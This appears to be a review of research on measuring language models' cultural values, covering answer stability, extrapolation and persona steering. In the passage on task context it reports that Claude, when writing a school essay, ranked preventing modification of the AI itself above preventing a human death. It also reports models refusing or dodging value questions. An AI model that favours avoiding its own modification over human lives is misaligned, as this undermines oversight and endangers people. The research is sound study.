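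Atari and colleagues blame the training text, summarising the problem as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out". English dominates online writing, and some 3.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023. Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, illustrates the effect text can have. In The Economist's tests, it answered that God was extremely important and that it was very proud to be a British citizen. But Talkie also differs from modern models in other ways, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference in their answers comes from the text.

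Better evidence comes from Hannah Waight and colleagues, whose work The Economist also describes. They put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favoured its government, compared with the answers in English. This may still be consistent with the finding by Durmus and colleagues that asking in Russian did not make a model answer like Russians, because state-controlled media may express different opinions from the public's, and a model learns from whoever publishes the text. Training a model on text in a local language may not give it local values either. Nguyen and Ahmad cite Naous and colleagues (2024), who found that even models trained only on Arabic defaulted to Western cultural references.

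The evidence about fine-tuning is mixed. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's fine-tuned models resembled the annotators the company had described in an earlier paper. These annotators were mostly young, college-educated, and white or Southeast Asian, and almost none were 65 or older. Older Americans were also among the groups that every model represented poorly. But many of these annotators were not Western, and OpenAI may have used different annotators for the models in the study. Annotators also follow a company's guidelines, so their influence is hard to separate from the company's.

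Durmus and colleagues, by contrast, found that the amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on which countries' opinions the Anthropic model resembled. The two results are compatible, because the training text could put a model closer to rich, well-connected countries while fine-tuning moves it towards liberal and educated people within them.

Tao and colleagues suggest that human feedback made GPT-3.5 Turbo more secular than text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. But Santurkar and colleagues list text-davinci-002 among the models already fine-tuned to suit human preferences, which weakens the comparison.

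Mazeika and colleagues favour the training text for a different reason. They found that more capable models had more similar utilities, even across companies, and suspect that overlapping pre-training data is the cause. Similar fine-tuning methods could have the same effect, since fine-tuning can also change a model's choices. When they trained a small Llama model on the choices of a simulated assembly of American citizens, the share of its choices that matched the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

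A cleaner test would fine-tune several copies of one pre-trained model by the same method, each with annotators from a different country, such as Nigeria, India or the United States. If each copy moved towards its own annotators' country, the annotators' values would be an important cause of the shift. If all the copies moved in the same direction, the developer's method would be the more likely cause. A second experiment could vary the pre-training text while keeping the annotators and method fixed. None of these studies ran either experiment. Outsiders cannot work out the answer from the commercial models because OpenAI has disclosed little about its training data since GPT-3, as Tao and colleagues note.

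## Three requirements for a claim of cultural alignment: stability, extrapolability and steerability

A study that places a model near Finland or Sweden generalizes from the model's answers to particular questions, in particular wordings, to the model itself. Khan and colleagues argue that this step depends on three assumptions that survey studies seldom test: stability, extrapolability and steerability. They say researchers have borrowed questionnaires from social science but often not the checks that should go with them. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) later supported this criticism with a review of fourteen earlier instruments for measuring language models' values or cultural orientation, only three of which came with statistics on whether the measurements were repeatable.

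### What each requirement allows a researcher to infer

Stability means that a model's cultural alignment generally stays the same when the method changes but the meaning of the question does not. It allows a researcher to draw conclusions about the model from its answers to one wording. Suppose a model answers that religion is "rather important" when the options run from most to least important, and "not very important" when they run the other way. These answers show an effect of option order but reveal little about the model's position on religion. Khan and colleagues had reason to doubt that models were stable before they ran any experiments, because Röttger and colleagues (2024) had found that small changes in phrasing could change models' answers by more than the differences between the preferences under study.

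Extrapolability means that alignment with a culture on a narrow set of issues generally predicts alignment with it on untested issues. For example, none of the ten items behind the Inglehart-Welzel map covers how adults should treat their ageing parents, so inferring a model's alignment on that issue from the map requires extrapolability. One reason to doubt that alignment extrapolates is that countries' scores on different cultural dimensions are only partly correlated. Another is that the fine-tuned OpenAI models that Santurkar and colleagues found to be close to liberals gave notably conservative answers about religion.

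A model is steerable if prompts can reliably make it adopt coherent stances that accurately reflect those of particular cultures. A researcher can then treat its reply to "answer as a Jordanian" as a guide to what Jordanians think. A model can meet some of these conditions without the others. If it portrays every Jordanian with the same stereotype, it is reliable and coherent but inaccurate. Khan and colleagues point out that fine-tuning usually rewards replies that annotators approve of, which does not guarantee that a persona is accurate.

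### Three invented models

No requirement follows from the other two, as three imaginary models show.

"Always Canadian" gives the answers typical of Canadians on every subject and in every wording, even when prompted to answer as a Jordanian. "Order-dependent" portrays any country accurately on request, but its default answers on every subject resemble Swedes' when the options are in one order and Jordanians' when they are in the other. "Japanese on family" matches the Japanese on family questions in every wording, but consistently differs from them on trust. It can also portray any country on request.

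| Model | Stable by default? | Extrapolable? | Steerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Canadian | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order-dependent | No | Yes, within either order | Yes |
| Japanese on family | Yes | No | Yes |

A researcher who used only one order of answer options would wrongly report that the order-dependent model had Swedish values, and one who asked only about family would wrongly report that the last model had Japanese values. Testing the models with persona prompts would not reveal either mistake, because both models would pass.

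Real models can also be stable without being accurate. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a test using survey questions with two mutually exclusive answers. The researchers asked about each answer separately and counted the model as stable if it accepted exactly one. On GlobalOpinionQA, a model that had only been pre-trained, with no examples in its prompt, was highly stable but had low accuracy.

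Requirements that are logically separate may still be linked in practice. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* reports that steering a model along one cultural dimension, by altering its internal activity instead of its prompt, consistently shifted it along another as well. A developer who used this method to make a model more Japanese on family questions might make it less Japanese on something else.

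### Which claims need which requirements

A claim of cultural alignment needs only the requirements that its inference relies on.

| Claim | Stability | Extrapolability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's default answers about family match Japan's | Needed | Only to other family questions | Not needed |
| The model's default answers match Japan's in general | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
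| The model can portray Japanese people | Needed under the persona prompt | Needed for subjects not yet tested | Needed |
| The model's reply sets out every reasonable view | Not in this form | Not in this form | Not needed |

Some claims about a model can therefore hold even if it fails one of the requirements. The always-Canadian model has as clear a default orientation as possible, although no prompt can change it. Likewise, the failure of persona prompts would not refute the finding by Tao and colleagues that default answers lean towards self-expression. Someone who only wants accurate portrayals could use the order-dependent model and ignore its defaults.

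For a reply that sets out every reasonable view, the tests are coverage and validity instead, although rewording the question should not remove a view from the reply.

Some studies are now designed to distinguish claims about a model's default values from claims about how it portrays a culture. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* used one prompt that told models to answer "without adopting a culture or persona", another that asked for the values widely shared in a named culture, and a third that described an individual respondent. However, the analysis used English for the default answers and, except for Singapore, the local language for the portrayals, so the effects of role and language are again hard to separate.

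### How stable is stable enough?

Khan and colleagues' definitions use words such as "generally" and "reliably" without setting a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how precise the claim is. Suppose a model's position on the self-expression axis moves between 2.0 and 3.5 as the wording changes. The model always leans toward self-expression, but the country nearest to it may change.

Didenko and colleagues propose a weaker test, under which models only have to keep the same rank order when the role, topic, language or randomness setting changes. In their results, the order held even when scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. A stable order is enough to support the claim that one model gives more secular answers than another, but not the claim that a model is close to Finland, because Finland's score stays fixed when the model's score moves.

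Nguyen and Ahmad set a numerical threshold. For each model and question, they calculate

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ₁ + σ₂) ÷ σ₃

where σ₁ is the standard deviation of the model's answers when the same prompt is repeated, σ₂ is their standard deviation across rewordings, and σ₃ is the standard deviation of the different models' average answers. Above 1, the noise is larger than the differences between models that a researcher wants to interpret. If σ₁ is 0.4 and σ₂ is 0.8 on a ten-point question, and the models' averages have a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is a comfortable 0.6. But if the other models in the study were more alike, so that σ₃ was 1, the ratio would be 1.2. The same model would fail without having changed at all.

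The ratio also treats all random variation as noise, which is wrong for some claims. If 60% of a population supports Sunday opening and a model answers yes six times in ten, the model has a large σ₁ because it matches the population. For a claim about distributions, stability should mean that the share of yes answers stays near 60% when the wording changes.

Agreement between models cannot replace this test, although much of the case for a Western lean consists of such agreement. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, four models always answered 10, the highest possible score, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. A typical model had a low noise-to-signal ratio on this question, but that does not show how stable any particular model is.

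Refusals need separate treatment. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions of the prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad rightly exclude such cases, because recording them as zero variation would make a model that never answers look the most reliable.

### Do people meet these requirements?

Human answers also depend on how a researcher asks. Khan and colleagues chose to vary several features of the method, including the number of points on a rating scale and whether two things are judged together or separately, because these are known to affect people's answers. It would be unfair to count a shift against a model if a human sample would shift in the same way.

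This defence has limits. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of questions. Some pairs differed by a change that sways people, such as removing the middle option or replacing "not allowed" with "forbidden". Others differed only in misspellings that don't affect people's answers. No model reproduced the human pattern across all five kinds of change that sway people, and every model's answers shifted significantly in response to misspellings. People are also harder to sway when they are confident of their opinions, but the models showed no such tendency.

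Whether a model should share human inconsistencies depends on the claim being made about it. Suppose 60% of a population would "not allow" a certain kind of protest, but only 45% would "forbid" it. A model that portrays this population well should show the same drop. If a researcher is measuring the model's default orientation, its answers should ideally stay the same, since the two wordings mean the same thing. A model that reproduces the 60% may not reproduce the 45%, because Tjuatja and colleagues found that how well a model matched human opinion distributions did not indicate how human-like its reactions to rewording were.

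People would struggle with the other requirements too. Few individuals match their country's average on every subject, and Khan and colleagues found that even for countries, a few cultural dimensions were a poor guide to the full set. Most Canadians would presumably also answer a questionnaire badly if asked to respond as a Jordanian. But nobody proposes to survey Canadians to learn what Jordanians think. Researchers and companies do use models this way, so it is fair to expect them to show that those models are steerable.

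### When an answer should change

A good adviser gives different answers in different situations, so a fair test has to distinguish variation that the context justifies from variation that it does not. The philosopher Joshua May and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, draw this distinction in a *Nature* paper on moral competence. In the summary by UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. May and colleagues want tests to vary both relevant and irrelevant details and check that a model responds only to the relevant ones.

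The same idea makes stability more precise. Let r stand for everything in a prompt that bears on the answer, i for everything that does not, and f for the model's response. Stability requires

f(r, i) = f(r, i′)

for any two irrelevant details i and i′, such as two orders of the options. It does not require the response to stay the same when r changes. Advice on a wedding gift can differ between Osaka and Oslo without being unstable.

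Deciding what belongs in r can be difficult. Khan and colleagues had models judge job applicants' cover letters as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant, and treated these roles as trivial variations that should not change the verdict. But the manager's prompt also mentioned "an organization focused on improvement and progress". That could be a good reason to prefer a letter that stresses long-term goals, so some of the variation may have been justified.

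The task a model is doing raises the same problem. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) had five models choose between countries while reasoning in the context of a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no such task. The genre should not affect which country a model says has the higher life expectancy, but for some models it did. A change in which country a model says has "better vibes" would be harder to classify, since a Reddit post and a school essay have different readers.

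When the prompt included no task, all five models moved towards the mostly rich countries of the Global North, compared with their own averages across the contexts. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a neutral prompt is just another context, and recommend that researchers always report the context in which they measured a preference.

None of the three requirements fully covers this problem. Changing the task can change what is relevant, so a different answer does not necessarily violate stability. Khan and colleagues define extrapolability in terms of other issues, not other tasks. A model could therefore meet all three requirements on a questionnaire and still express different values when it drafts a news article.

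### What Khan and colleagues concede and recommend

Khan and colleagues conclude that the requirements do not hold in general for the five models they tested, all from early 2025 or earlier. They allow that the requirements may hold in particular circumstances, and they say they have not shown that evaluations of cultural alignment are "fundamentally invalid". They mainly warn against drawing broad conclusions from narrow tests, and they acknowledge that their own set of experiments is limited.

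Their first recommendation is pre-registration, which means recording hypotheses and methods before collecting data. This matters a great deal with language models because trying another prompt takes so little effort. Suppose a model has no real lean, but each wording has a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant lean by accident. A researcher who tries ten independent wordings then has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one significant result, and could report only the wording that produced it.

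*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) is an example of pre-registration. The researchers first explored GPT-5's answers and formed two hypotheses, including that models' answers differ less between societies than people's do. They registered both on 13 April 2026, before questioning GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For one exploratory analysis, they reported a different measure of agreement from the one they had planned, but they disclosed the change.

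Pre-registration prevents researchers from choosing a convenient prompt after seeing the results. It cannot make an unstable measurement stable, because a single registered prompt may happen to give unusual answers. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore recommend fixing the instructions in advance and reporting results for at least one alternative.

The second recommendation, adversarial testing or "red-teaming", goes further by looking for changes of method that would overturn the result. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues tested this finding adversarially, and the differences disappeared once the model could choose a neutral option.

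They suggest that future work fine-tune models specifically for steerability and consistent preferences. They also question whether researchers should focus on models' preferences at all, and propose studying how the use of these models shifts power and affects different communities.

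## Stability: whether answers survive a change of wording or task

An early sign that models' answers are unstable came from the Political Compass Test, which asks people whether they agree with 62 propositions and places them on two axes, from left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) put the propositions to GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model in ten nearly identical ways, asking for the model's "view", its "perspective" and so on. Each model's position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart in 2020. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 propositions and Mistral to 14, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording.

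When the models had to write a blog post or an opinion piece instead of picking an option, they also changed positions on about a third of the propositions, always from agreement to disagreement. Random errors would have gone both ways, so one of the two formats probably biased the answers.

### Reversing the answer options

Khan and colleagues looked for the same weakness in cultural surveys, using five larger models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They asked 180 poll questions, changing only the order of the options (most to least or least to most) and whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its full text. Every model's answers changed significantly.

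To judge the size of these changes, they rescaled all answers from 0 to 1 and compared the changes with the differences between 15 countries. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114, and the models' answers often changed by more than that.

This benchmark is easier to exceed than it seems. Neighbouring options on a four-point question are 0.33 apart, so a model that moved one step in the same direction on 34% of the questions would reach 0.114. Countries differ so little because each country's figure averages the answers of many people who disagree. The benchmark is still fair for the claims at issue, because a claim that a model is closer to Germany than to Turkey relies on differences of roughly this size.

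Reversing the list also changes which number goes with each answer, so the test can't distinguish a bias toward certain numbers from a bias toward certain places in the list.

The problem persists in recent work. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinion texts and measured how their agreement scores changed with the mixture. Reversing the order of the options, while leaving the letters A, B, C and so on in place, reversed the direction of the change in most cases. With only one order, researchers could have reported that a mixture made a model more favourable to an opinion when the other order showed the opposite.

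An obvious remedy is to ask every question with the options in both orders. Didenko and colleagues cite evidence that, with the same number of prompts, swapping the options gives more reliable results than repeating one prompt. Yet they kept a fixed order in their own main test. A pilot had found no substantial order effect, but they no longer have its details. Each of their questions offers two courses of action, one of which counts as secular or "emancipative", meaning that it puts personal choice, equality and having a say above obedience. A program could identify that option in 141 questions, and it came second in 129 of them, so a model that simply preferred second options would appear to hold secular or emancipative values.

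### Judging cover letters

A model might describe its values unsteadily and still act on them steadily. Khan and colleagues tested this with a hiring task. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in two opposing tones, such as individualist and collectivist, using 100 letters for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The five models then judged the 600 pairs while the researchers varied the method in four ways:

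- the model compared two letters or rated each one separately;
- it gave only a rating or also explained its reasons;
- the scale had four, five or six points;
- the model judged as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant.

| Tone of the letters | Compared or separate | With or without reasons | Scale points | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.07* | 0.29* |
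| Indulgence | 0.17* | 0.49* | 0.09* | 0.06 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.05 | 0.77* | 0.07* | 0.37* |
| Masculinity | 0.08* | 0.28* | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Power distance | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05* | 0.11 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.10* | 0.30 | 0.04* | 0.34* |

An asterisk marks an effect that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. The first two columns of figures give differences between two average ratings, and the last two give the standard deviation of three averages, so the first pair is not directly comparable with the second.

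Fourteen of the 24 effects are statistically significant, but significance is often a poor guide to the size of an effect. Changing the number of points on the scale almost always had a small but detectable effect, while asking for reasons had some very large effects. The models were also far more stable on some dimensions than on others, and their ratings of letters that differed in power distance hardly moved under any of the changes.

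Asking for reasons may also change more than the form of a question, because the model's answer can then reflect considerations it would otherwise leave out. The prompt was confusing, though, because it told the model to reason before rating but put the rating first in the reply template. Khan and colleagues also did not have people judge the letters, so it is unknown whether recruiters would have been more consistent.

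### Are people more consistent?

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) did compare models with people in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, and found the models were consistent by comparison. They used 8,000 questions, including translations, on more than 300 topics, most of them written by GPT-4. They asked models rewordings of the same question, related questions on one topic, the same question in up to four languages, and questions that called for either a choice or free text. Of their 165 human participants, 81 answered rewordings and 84 answered related questions.

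The inconsistency score is 0 if the answers never change and .46 if they split evenly between full support and full opposition. On related questions about American topics, people averaged .29, Llama 3 averaged .19, and the version of Llama 3 with only pre-training averaged .12. Models with at least 34 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, were about as consistent as the participants or more so. Llama 3 also tended to be inconsistent on the same topics as people, scoring about .4 on euthanasia and 0 on women's rights.

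Some of this inconsistency is reasonable. A person can find euthanasia morally acceptable and still oppose legalising it, perhaps out of fear of abuse. The large models also gave consistent answers to reworded questions, where inconsistency would be harder to justify.

Both studies tested GPT-4o, so differences between models cannot fully explain why Moore and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion than Khan and colleagues. Much of the gap comes from what each study counts as a change. Moore and colleagues measured inconsistency using the probabilities a model assigned to the options. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 55% in one wording and 45% in another, its preferred answer changes, but its inconsistency score is only about .04. Khan and colleagues recorded the answer the model gave with randomness set to zero, so they would have counted the same shift as a complete switch.

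The same choice favours models over people. The researchers could observe only a participant's chosen answer, not their probabilities, so a person undecided between yes and no who switched once in two questions would get the full .46. The choice may also help explain why the pre-trained version of Llama 3 did best. A model that spreads its probability fairly evenly over the options in every wording will look consistent, even if its answers reflect no view.

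The answer options also differed. Most of those in Moore and colleagues' questions amounted to support or opposition, sometimes with a neutral option. A model that moved from "very important" to "rather important" on a poll question would have stayed on the same side of a yes-or-no question.

Finally, the studies judge consistency by different standards. Moore and colleagues asked whether a model is as consistent as one person, while Khan and colleagues asked whether its shifts are small compared with the differences between countries. The second standard is much harder to meet. Studies of cultural alignment compare a single model with national averages, which are far steadier than any individual's answers, so the model needs to be more consistent than one person.

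### How much noise is in a position on the map?

Nguyen and Ahmad measured the noise in models' answers to the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, small Chinese models and AceGPT-7B, which was trained for Arabic speakers. They repeated one prompt ten times to measure sampling noise, and used 30 prompts to measure the effect of wording. These 30 prompts combined ten descriptions of an ordinary person with three tones. The standard tone was neutral, the friendly one used phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative one told the model to answer "directly and decisively".

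The noise-to-signal ratio is the sum of the standard deviations across repeats and across wordings, divided by the standard deviation of the models' average answers. For the question on national pride, Google's small Gemma 2 model had a standard deviation of 0.52 across repeats and 0.45 across wordings, while the models' averages had a standard deviation of 0.70. The ratio is therefore about 1.4, above the threshold of 1.

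Of the 117 model-question pairs with enough answers, 49 had a ratio above 1, and 14 of those were above 2. The median ratio was 0.87, and the worst was 5.56, for AceGPT-7B on abortion.

| Model | Median ratio | Questions above 1 | Position, survival to self-expression | Position, traditional to secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 | 6.05 | −1.72 |
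| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Yi-6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 | 3.28 | 0.53 |

Size does not explain the pattern. GPT-4o was noisier than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Alibaba's tiny Qwen2.5-3B was the steadiest model of all. Qwen2.5-3B was also so secular that it fell above the top of the researchers' chart, so a steady position can be far from any population's. Claude's noise figures are probably too low, because Nguyen and Ahmad could not vary its random seed and recorded its sampling noise as zero.

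The share of pairs above 1 depends partly on how the two kinds of noise are combined. Nguyen and Ahmad added them to get an upper limit. If the two are independent, the standard method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. For Gemma 2 on national pride, this gives 0.98 instead of 1.4, so the pair would just pass.

The signal, as they define it, is the spread between models, not between countries. A low ratio therefore means that a researcher can tell one model from another, but not necessarily whether a model is closer to Finland or to Jordan. Khan and colleagues' benchmark of 0.114, which is based on countries, is better suited to that question.

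Changing the prompt's tone moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.41 units on the map, but Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. In the study by Tao and colleagues, GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland, so a shift of 2.41 is more than enough to change which country a model is nearest to. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone pushed models further towards self-expression and secular values. A researcher who uses either tone could therefore find a stronger Western lean than one who uses a neutral prompt.

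Nguyen and Ahmad also report "sign flips", counting any answer that differs from the one to the original prompt, whether or not it changes from approval to disapproval. Claude's answer to the question on homosexuality flipped in 25 of 29 rewordings, but the standard deviation of its answers was only 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so many of the flips must have been changes of a point or two.

### When a model declines to answer

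Two of the twelve models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer some questions. Llama 3.1 8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT-7B did not answer the one on national pride under any of the 30 prompts. These refusals depended on the settings. When the researchers repeated one prompt with more randomness, Llama gave a usable answer on homosexuality three times out of ten, and AceGPT gave one on national pride five times out of ten.

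Missing answers do more harm here than they would on random questions. Developers train models to be careful about homosexuality, abortion and the nation, and attitudes to these topics are among the things that best separate countries on the map. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that successful safety training can make a model harder to place.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can change the results. AceGPT sometimes refused to answer "How important is God in your life?", so researchers in one study first asked about "the role of God" instead. That wording had the highest median ratio of the ten questions, at 1.45. When they restored the original wording, the median fell to 0.95.

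The models still leaned Western despite this noise. Under the standard tone, Nguyen and Ahmad could place ten models on the map, all in the self-expression half. The average position of these models was only 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues reported for OpenAI's models. Individual models were much more scattered, as the table shows. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction in which models lean than for which country any one of them resembles. It also covers only English prompts, and most of the twelve models were small or already old in 2026.

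### What does a neutral answer mean?

Forcing a model to choose can also produce preferences that disappear when it is allowed a neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues, who inferred "exchange rates" between lives in different countries, had allowed GPT-4o to reply only "A" or "B". Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same eleven countries, asking whether the model would save one person from one country or one person from another. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but on a five-point scale it chose the midpoint, "No preference", in every comparison, so every country scored 0.50.

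Khan and colleagues interpret this as GPT-4o valuing human lives equally. That is possible, and the result does show that the reported hierarchy depends on the format. But if GPT-4o were completely indifferent, its forced answers should also have cancelled out, apart from chance, because the researchers presented each pair in both orders. The four-point scale instead produced a hierarchy, so GPT-4o may have had a weak preference that it expressed only when forced to choose.

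"No preference" can also be a way to avoid answering. When Röttger and colleagues let ten models respond freely to political propositions, many replies did not pick an option. In a sample of 100 such replies, 95% emphasised that the model could not express an opinion and 63% argued for both sides, while only 6% were outright refusals. Fine-tuning seems to have taught these models to avoid taking sides, and choosing a midpoint lets them do so.

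In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed two neutral answers, "Equal Preference" and "Depends". The share of neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models. Some models, including Qwen-3-8B, mostly chose "Depends", which does not mean that the two values are equally important. A single midpoint would not have separated these answers from real indifference.

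Their comparison does not settle how to interpret GPT-4o's answers, though. Whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on the situation. When the model chooses between two strangers and knows only their nationalities, its answer has much less to depend on, so it is more natural to conclude that it values them equally.

Mahajan and colleagues also found evidence that forced choices contain some information. They compared models' rankings of the abstract values with rankings inferred from forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the model also had to choose in the abstract comparisons. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer neutrally in those comparisons and the researchers ignored the neutral answers. Forced choices therefore seem to mix firm preferences with answers that could easily have gone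 the other way.

Khan and colleagues only compared one life with one life. A better test of GPT-4o would vary the number of lives. A model that values all lives equally should save two Nigerians over one American, and two Americans over one Nigerian. If GPT-4o answered "No preference" in those cases as well, it would be avoiding the question.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) applied a related test to other outcomes from the study by Mazeika and colleagues. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes, wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and asked models to choose between every version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. For each outcome and alternative, a model passed if it never chose a stronger version less often than a weaker one.

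OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models passed the test between 25% and 54% of the time without reasoning, and between 58% and 74% with it. The mid-sized model did better than the largest one in both conditions, which is evidence against coherence simply growing with capability. But the test is strict, because a model fails if its choices dip from 50% to 48% at a single step, even if they rise at all the others. Ajayi and colleagues' results therefore cast more doubt on whether models have precise preferences than on whether they have preferences at all.

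### Changing the task

Outside a survey, a model usually expresses values while doing another task. Trhlik and colleagues collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models during four writing tasks, such as a news article or a Reddit post, and in a fifth condition with no task. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. In the other, they chose between 50 outcomes, including sums of money, deaths averted, animals saved and nuclear war.

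Changing the task affected the results more than changing the wording. For Llama 3.3 70B, switching tasks significantly changed the comparisons of countries in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the prompt and 5% for changing the randomness setting. Researchers who only reword their questions could therefore judge a model stable and miss a larger source of variation.

In the experiment on outcomes, the overall order of the outcomes barely changed from task to task. The average rank correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of tasks.

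These figures are compatible because a rank correlation over a long list forgives local disorder. For n outcomes that each move by some number of places d, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of all d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

With 50 outcomes, 48 of them could each move four places in the ranking and the correlation would still be 0.96. All five models will prefer saving a life to owing money whatever they are writing, and such easy comparisons keep the correlation high. Within the category of human lives, where the outcomes differ mainly by region, the correlation averaged 0.88 and was 0.71 for the two tasks whose rankings differed most. This category is the most relevant to claims that a model favours people from certain countries.

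Magnitudes were the least stable. Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates by dividing the utility of one outcome by that of another, then compared each pair's highest and lowest rates across the five conditions. For the median pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio ranged from 1.69 for the smallest Llama model to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The exchange rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89.

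Comparing the highest and lowest of five estimates makes the variation look large, since chance alone would produce some gap between them. Comparing two conditions at a time gives a smaller typical difference, a factor of 1.55. Even so, the choice of task could affect a conclusion about safety. When Claude was writing a school essay, preventing modification of the AI itself ranked above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death might occur. The same was true for two regions when it was writing a video script, and for none in the other three conditions.

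The exchange rates between countries that Mazeika and colleagues reported are especially fragile because their formula turns small differences in utility into large ratios. In the earlier example, a model that chose one Japanese life over one American life 68% of the time had an exchange rate of ten to one. If it made that choice 63% of the time and nothing else changed, the rate would be five to one.

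Among the twenty newer models tested by Didenko and colleagues, the broad ranking was again more stable than exact positions. On average, the models chose the secular or emancipative option 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but only 57% when acting as someone's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still ranked first or second on both axes in every role, and GPT-5 was always among the five least emancipative models. Models in the middle of the table moved by nine places or more. T-lite, a Russian model, ranked 19th of 20 on the emancipative axis in one role and 4th in another. A researcher could safely report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave more emancipative answers than GPT-5 on these questions, but T-lite's position relative to other models would depend on the role.

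## Extrapolability: whether a match on some questions or on the average extends further

Even if a model's answers are perfectly stable, they cover only certain questions, and researchers usually compare them with a national average. Anyone who concludes from a match with the Japanese average that the model shares Japanese values is also inferring that the match extends to issues outside the questionnaire and to the individual people who were averaged.

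### From some issues to others

Khan and colleagues tested whether findings on some issues extend to others, using 65 countries with complete data for Hofstede's six dimensions. They used k-means, an algorithm that groups countries with similar scores into a chosen number of clusters. If a few dimensions were enough to characterise a culture, they would produce much the same clusters as all six. Khan and colleagues therefore clustered the countries on every subset of the dimensions and compared the clusters with those from all six.

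They measured the agreement with the adjusted Rand index. To calculate it, take every pair of countries and check whether the two clusterings treat the pair alike, either by putting both countries in one group or by separating them. Let R be the share of pairs that they treat alike, and E the share to expect from shuffling the countries at random among groups of the same sizes. Then

adjusted Rand index = (R − E) ÷ (1 − E)

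so identical clusterings score 1 and random ones score 0 on average. Suppose one clustering divides six countries into A, B, C and D, E, F, and another moves D into the first group. They agree on 10 of the 15 pairs, so R is 0.67. But chance alone would give 0.51, so the index is only 0.32.

With only a few dimensions, the index was close to what random groups would score, but it rose above 0.8 with most of the dimensions. This held for both the human scores and the scores that models produced when answering as people from these countries.

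The rise is less encouraging than it looks, because every subset of dimensions is part of the full set used for the clustering it is compared with. K-means works with squared distances between countries, which add up across dimensions. If the six dimensions were independent and varied equally, the correlation between squared distances on k dimensions and those on all six would be √(k/6), which is 0.41 for one dimension, 0.71 for three and 0.91 for five. The Rand index is not a correlation, but it would rise for the same reason, even though no dimension carried information about another.

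High agreement with four or five dimensions is therefore no evidence of extrapolability. The low agreement with one or two is more convincing evidence against it, because it was hardly better than chance despite this built-in advantage. A cleaner test would cluster the countries on three dimensions, cluster them again on the other three, and compare the results for each of the ten ways to split the six dimensions.

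The models' results have another weakness. To save computation, Khan and colleagues randomly divided the 65 countries into five groups of 13 and had each of their five models answer for one group. As a result, 1,690 of the 2,080 possible pairs of countries involve two different models, so a gap between Brazil and Norway may really be a gap between GPT-4o and Llama. If one model tends to give extreme answers, its 13 countries may also end up in the same cluster whichever dimensions the researchers use, which would make the clusterings agree more. This could be why the models' clusterings matched their reference better than the human ones did, especially when many dimensions were included.

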